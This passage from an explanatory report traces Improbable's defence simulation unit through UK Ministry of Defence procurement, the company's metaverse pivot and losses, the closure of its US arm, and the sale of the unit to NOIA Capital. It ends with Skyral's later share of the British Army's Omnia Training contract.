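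The platform also needed data from other organisations. Robinson told Lye that it could draw on social media, health records, population figures and mobile phone networks. Each has a different owner with its own rules, and a defence customer could not simply order a health department or a phone company to share its data. The digital twin largely avoided this problem because the customer owned the network, which may be one reason the twin got past the pilot stage.

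Robinson was still optimistic, arguing that armed forces have adopted new technology well when the stakes were high enough, as with nuclear weapons, satellites and submarines. These examples are less encouraging for a young company than for defence as a whole, because governments spent enormous sums on those technologies over many years.

### What the ministry bought afterwards

The MoD kept trying similar technology from other companies. In July 2022, a year after Improbable's pathfinder was due to end, the British Army gave a pathfinder contract to Hadean, a London rival, for a simulation demonstrator that ran across many computers in the cloud, EDR Magazine reported. In November 2024 Hadean won a larger agreement with Defence Digital. Shephard's *UK MoD awards Hadean a £20 million deal for innovative solutions* (2024) quoted Nick Brown, Hadean's head of defence, as saying that the agreement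 made its products "available to the whole of the MoD".

The official notice, the Ministry of Defence's *Hadean EA Lite* (2024), gives the value as "up to" £20 million in one field and lists a total of £2 million in another, so the headline figure is best read as a ceiling. The stated purpose was to test the demand for Hadean's technology and what it could do, so the ministry was still testing this kind of product more than five years after the SSE demonstrator began. The agreement is open to the whole ministry, which deals with part of Robinson's complaint because a second branch can order without starting again. But its terms limit it to research and development, so even after a successful trial the technology would need another contract before it could go into regular service.

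Boeing supports Gladiator, a system in regular use that connects simulators at different sites so that aircrew, air controllers and the troops who direct air and artillery strikes can train together. Defence Equipment and Support's *Boeing Defence UK awarded £16.9m Contract for Gladiator Synthetic Training System* describes a £16.9 million extension of two years and three months, or about £7.5 million a year. An earlier notice, the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Operational Training Capability (Air) Core Systems and Services Contract* (2025), listed £25 million. The announcement includes an option for three more months, but at the same rate that would add only about £1.9 million, too little to explain the difference.

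Gladiator started from a narrower need than Improbable, which had taken on the harder part of the market. Pilots and controllers already had simulators and already had to practise together, so the job was to connect the simulators. The MoD owns the core system, runs it at RAF Waddington, an air base in Lincolnshire, and pays Boeing to support and extend it. Progress has still been slow, and several types of simulator had yet to be connected when the ministry extended the contract. Halldale's *DST* judged that air training led the field in Britain, with land training "some lengths behind".

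The ministry accepted much of Improbable's argument about waste. The Ministry of Defence's *Synthetic Environment Service (SES)* (2024) gave notice of a possible £20 million purchase of a service to maintain terrain data and 3D models for reuse across defence. The models would have to work in standard formats, and users would reach them through the ministry's Defence Simulation Centre. A separate £19 million contract, recorded in Stotles' *Enterprise AI, Modelling and Simulation Core and Embedded Teams*, pays PA Consulting to support a simulation service for all of defence. The ministry seems to have wanted the shared library that Improbable described, but with itself as the broker.

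According to Stotles' *Army Collective Training Service (ACTS)*, the Army sought a "Strategic Training Partner" to help it develop and run its collective training programme. It paid the shortlisted bidders for development work before choosing one. In July 2026 the ministry announced a £2 billion, 15-year contract with a consortium led by Raytheon UK to train up to 60,000 soldiers a year. The Ministry of Defence's *AI battle lab to prepare British Army for modern warfare* lists Skyral as one of the consortium's five members but does not give its share of the money. Under its previous owner, the business had run the 2020 pathfinder that was meant to inform the programme.

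## Defence within Improbable's wider business, and the sale

Defence was an awkward fit for Improbable long before the company sold that business. In March 2018 Narula, the chief executive, was putting games first, although the US Army had supplied most of the company's revenue in the year to May 2017. Bloomberg reported Narula as saying that the company's backers supported this choice, including SoftBank, a Japanese telecoms and investment group, and the venture capital fund Andreessen Horowitz.

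### What games and defence could offer each other

Software that keeps one virtual world consistent across many computers is expensive to write, and defence customers could help pay for it. Improbable's entry in a government supplier catalogue, *IMPROBABLE WORLDS LIMITED* (Digital Marketplace), described the defence business as applying "our technologies and skills" to national security. In a company statement, Improbable (2021) treated games, social events and "simulations of the real world for training and planning" as three kinds of virtual world.

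The games business could give defence engineers used to handling large numbers of players, and access to far more capital than a small defence supplier could normally raise. In return, it could gain a second market and some income during the years before its games came out. But work done for one group of customers only partly helped the other, because game studios needed cheap hosting and simple tools, while military analysts needed repeatable runs and software that worked at secure sites.

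The government income also proved unreliable. Business Insider's *Hyped British gaming startup Improbable is losing money but grew sales 10,000%* reported that revenue rose from £72,331 in the year to May 2016 to £7.85 million the following year, mostly through the US subsidiary. Revenue then fell to £580,000 a year later, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Improbable's losses rose 65% last year to £63.7 million*, most likely because Improbable had already booked most of the Army's money and had no contract of similar size to follow it.

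Games built on SpatialOS were in trouble too. In May 2019 Bossa Studios announced it would close *Worlds Adrift*, the best known of them, after little more than a year on sale in unfinished form. Another studio closed its SpatialOS game, and a third went into administration. Palmer (2021), in *Can Improbable get its metaverse ambitions back on track*, reported that developers had found the platform expensive and difficult to use. In its 2021 statement, Improbable called stories about its first product "wildly out of date".

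### The investors who covered the losses

Improbable earned little revenue from either side of its business and relied on its investors' money. In May 2017, when it had about 200 employees, it raised $502 million in a round led by SoftBank, which took a non-controlling stake, according to *SoftBank sinks $500M into UK virtual reality startup* (2017).

NetEase, a large Chinese games company already making games with SpatialOS, followed in July 2018. It invested $50 million and bought a similar amount of stock from existing shareholders, in a deal that valued Improbable at about $2 billion, the South China Morning Post reported. Game Developer's *NetEase invests $50M in Improbable, to use SpatialOS in upcoming game* quoted a press release that called the holding a "small stake". No reliable source appears to have raised the Chinese shareholding as a concern for the defence business.

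Some of the investors' money went into defence. In the year to May 2019, Improbable expanded its offices in London and Virginia because of what it called early commercial traction there, GamesIndustry.biz reported. It was also entering the Chinese market and enlarging a games studio in Edmonton, Canada. Revenue that year was £1.2 million, and the operating loss rose to £63.7 million from £38.5 million the year before. The loss before tax was smaller, at £39 million, because of foreign exchange gains, according to Eastern Eye. The directors acknowledged that the technology was "not yet demonstrating self-sustaining profitability" but said SoftBank's funding had "significantly de-risked this in the near term".

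The losses then grew faster. Improbable lost £64.8 million before tax in the seven months to December 2019, according to *SoftBank-backed Improbable sees pre-tax losses rise to $88.5 million*. In 2020 it lost £117.5 million on revenue of just under £19 million. Palmer calculated in September 2021 that the £205.5 million left from its share capital would last less than two years at that rate.

Palmer described defence as a way to "earn some interim revenue" while Improbable pursued its main ambition. The unit had not broken even, but it had won contracts worth more than £25 million from the UK military. The SSE and the Army pathfinder were reported to be worth £13.8 million together, and Palmer did not list the contracts that made up the rest. The other source of interim revenue was a division that helped outside studios build and run multiplayer games. It had more than 60 customers, and Narula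 expected it to break even in 2022.

### The turn to the metaverse

Improbable's main ambition was by then the metaverse, meaning shared, lasting online worlds where people could meet as well as play. In September 2021 it unveiled Project Morpheus, technology meant to put up to 10,000 players in one space, compared with 100 in a match of the popular game *Fortnite*. Facebook renamed itself Meta the following month, and investors became very interested in the idea. Improbable launched its metaverse strategy at the end of the year.

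In April 2022 Improbable raised £115 million from investors including Andreessen Horowitz and a SoftBank fund, according to UKTN's *VR startup Improbable to make job cuts*. It raised the money to build M², a platform on which other companies could create virtual worlds. In the same month it agreed to develop a virtual world for Yuga Labs, the company behind the Bored Ape Yacht Club digital collectibles. In July more than 4,600 people took part in a trial of it at the same time.

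This business suited Improbable in a way that defence had not. It used the company's skill with crowds, customers didn't need predictions, and they could hold a public event three months after signing a contract. Walbanke's *Metaverse technology company Improbable set for £100m* quotes Narula as telling the Financial Times, "We found product-market fit in a new sector", meaning a product that enough customers want to buy. Walbanke thought Improbable had underdelivered up to then, except in its simulation work for the British and American militaries.

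Improbable's *Strategy Day ’22* (2022), a summary of the plans it presented that October, still included defence. Revenue had risen to £30 million in 2021, mainly because of services to games companies, though the company lost £149 million that year, according to UKTN (2024). Improbable said it had continued "substantial investment" in "promising Defence activity", and that military users had its planning and training software in "live international military deployments". This was Improbable's strongest claim of operational use, but the company named neither the forces nor the deployments.

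Two other announcements that day mattered more for the defence unit. Improbable said it could achieve sustained profit during 2023, which left little time for a loss-making unit. It was also closing a $100 million funding round, at a valuation above $3 billion, led by Elrond, which ran a blockchain, the kind of shared digital ledger that underlies cryptocurrencies. Improbable therefore now depended on the crypto industry for new capital as well as customers.

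### Why the American business closed

In early December 2022 the American subsidiary demonstrated Skyral at I/ITSEC, and one of its executives moderated a panel on the "military metaverse". Within days Improbable was closing the subsidiary. Breaking Defense's *Military metaverse firm Improbable shuts down US defense arm* (2022) reported that staff began to hear the news late on Thursday, 8 December.

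Dohrman had written to the subsidiary's American customers the day before. In the letter, which Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* quoted, Dohrman blamed "external factors", mainly the trouble in the cryptocurrency market and the collapse of FTX, a large crypto exchange that had gone bankrupt in November. Dohrman wrote that some of the parent company's investors and metaverse customers "were heavily leveraged" with FTX.

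Dohrman's LinkedIn post that Saturday had a different emphasis. It called the decision "heartbreaking" and attributed it to Improbable's "refocus on its commercial metaverse business" and its need to become profitable sooner in a bad economy. Dohrman added that the decision did not reflect the quality of the work or the success of the American business. Marine Boulot, a spokeswoman for Improbable, also cited profitability and economic conditions and did not mention crypto. She told Breaking Defense that Improbable Defence had decided to concentrate on the profitable parts of its business, "which meant unfortunately closing the US office". She called that office "a relatively small part" of the defence unit and said Improbable would seek further American work through local partners.

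These explanations are compatible, since a parent whose investors and customers had lost money would need to make a profit sooner, but they differ on how much the American unit's own results mattered. Boulot implied that the office was unprofitable and Dohrman defended its success, but neither gave figures.

The timing partly supports Dohrman's letter. Improbable was still advertising its investment in defence in October, FTX collapsed in November, and the closure came in December. But the defence unit had been losing money since at least September 2021, and Improbable had set its profit target before FTX failed. The crypto crash does not seem to have left the company short of cash either. UKTN's later article says Improbable had raised $262 million in the metaverse boom by the end of 2022, which matches the April and October rounds combined, and Improbable (2023) reported £140 million of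 cash at the end of that year. FTX's collapse probably hastened a cut that the defence unit's losses had already made likely.

It is unclear how much American work was lost. Defense One could not establish how many contracts the subsidiary held, though Dohrman had written early in 2022 that it was taking part in the Army's Project Convergence experiments. Boulot said the company was working on a handover plan for its existing contracts. Employees expected the subsidiary to close on 31 December.

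Improbable next made cuts in Britain. A company representative told Tech.eu that it was dealing with "the remaining parts" of the defence unit that did not yet make money, so that the unit would be profitable early in 2023 (*Charting a course to profitability, Improbable looking at layoffs*, 2022). A spokesperson told UKTN that defence was its only business that was not yet profitable. That claim probably left out central costs such as research, because Improbable as a whole still lost £19 million in 2022. Sky News expected the company to cut more than 10% of its 950 jobs. Cooke later reported 95 redundancies in the defence team (*Improbable to sell off metaverse defence business*, 2023).

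### The sale to NOIA Capital

In early 2023 Improbable confirmed that it had discussed selling what was left of its defence business. It had "made no mystery of the fact" that it would look for the best path for defence while it concentrated on the metaverse, according to a statement in Shephard Media's *Improbable in talks to sell defence business following US closure*. On 5 June it announced an agreement with a group of investors under NOIA Capital. The group included the firm Kingsway.

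About 70 engineers and modellers would move to the new owners, along with the MoD contracts. If Cooke's figure is right, more people had lost their jobs in December than were transferring. Improbable did not disclose the price. The deal still needed the British government's approval, which the company expected to take three to six months. A spokesperson told Cooke that Improbable had restructured the unit before the sale to make it profitable, but gave no figures.

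Lipka said the business was on its way to becoming "one of the first new prime contractors in decades in the UK market". This was ambitious for a team of that size. Robinson, who remained chief executive, spoke more modestly of taking the business into new industries and countries.

Cooke reported that Skyral and M² were based on the same technology. The announcement did not cover who would own the shared code after the sale or whether the two companies would keep developing it together. Improbable also kept an interest in simulating the real world. In 2023 it launched Enterprise Insights, a venture that built digital twins of supply chains and automated warehouses.

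Improbable's finances improved sharply over this period. Revenue reached £78 million in 2022, and in 2023 the company made its first profit, £11 million on revenue of £66 million. It credited growth, cost discipline and "divestment of high-value assets". At the end of 2023 it also sold its games services business, so within a year it had sold both businesses that Palmer had described as sources of interim revenue. It is impossible to tell how much the defence sale contributed to the profit without knowing the price.

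### Skyral as an independent company

The defence business reappeared under the name Skyral in December 2023. *Second chances?* (Ebbutt, 2023) reports that it announced several contracts with the British government and commercial clients, each lasting more than a year and together worth up to $36 million. The company did not say how much of the total came from each group. Robinson, still chief executive, told Ebbutt that the work focused on human behaviour in hostile activity short of open war. He also wanted to help with infrastructure planning and supply chains, which put Skyral close to its former parent's new venture.

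In June 2025 Skyral raised $20 million (£15 million) in a round that NOIA led with Accrete Capital. NOIA had also led the purchase, so the round is better evidence of an owner's commitment than of a new investor's judgement. Skyral's announcement (2025) dated its founding to June 2023 but claimed that more than $100 million had already gone into research and development. Improbable must have spent most of that, since a two-year-old company raising $20 million is unlikely to have spent so much itself. Skyral also counted the Army pathfinder of 2020, which predates its founding, among its achievements.

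By then civilian work had become a large part of what Skyral advertised. The announcement listed healthcare and infrastructure beside defence, and cited models of Covid scenarios for the British government. Skyral also claimed to have identified ways to reduce child stunting (poor growth usually caused by bad nutrition) in Indonesia "over 50 times faster than conventional methods". This figure refers to the speed of the analysis, and Skyral did not report whether anyone had acted on the findings or whether stunting fell.

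The announcement named Naomi Hulme and Jason Kennedy as co-founders and joint leaders, and did not mention Robinson. Hulme had joined Improbable from BAE Systems in January 2021 and moved to Skyral in October 2023, according to The Org's staff profile *Naomi Hulme*. By July 2026 Hulme was chief executive, so Robinson had left that post at some point after December 2023. No public explanation of the change has been found, and it is not clear whether he stayed with the company in another role.

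Skyral had a part in the Army training contract because of a decision made while Improbable owned the business. Raytheon UK named Improbable Defence as a partner when it formed the Omnia Training consortium, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Omnia Training to bid for UK Army Collective Training Transformation Programme*. Defense Advancement's *Raytheon-led Team Bids for British Army Collective Training Transformation Program* (2022) reported the bid on 28 November 2022, less than a fortnight before the American closure. The consortium won more than three and a half years later, after Improbable had sold the business.

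Skyral's share is £88.6 million, according to Mishcon de Reya (2026), the law firm that advised it. That is about 4% of the £2 billion total, or just under £6 million a year if paid evenly over 15 years. Skyral's share is still roughly three times the ceiling on all the contracts it announced in 2023. Skyral won this order, its largest known, as a subcontractor to Raytheon UK, and has not become the prime contractor Lipka hoped it would be.

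The training will run on a digital platform called the Combat Laboratory, which is meant to serve groups of 100 to 50,000 soldiers. The Ministry of Defence describes Skyral's software as a "sovereign" capability whose intellectual property is "firmly under UK control", although the company's lead investor is in Luxembourg. A British company can own the rights to its software whoever holds its shares. Raytheon UK gives 2030 as the date for full operational capability in *Omnia Training secures contract to transform British Army training* (2026).
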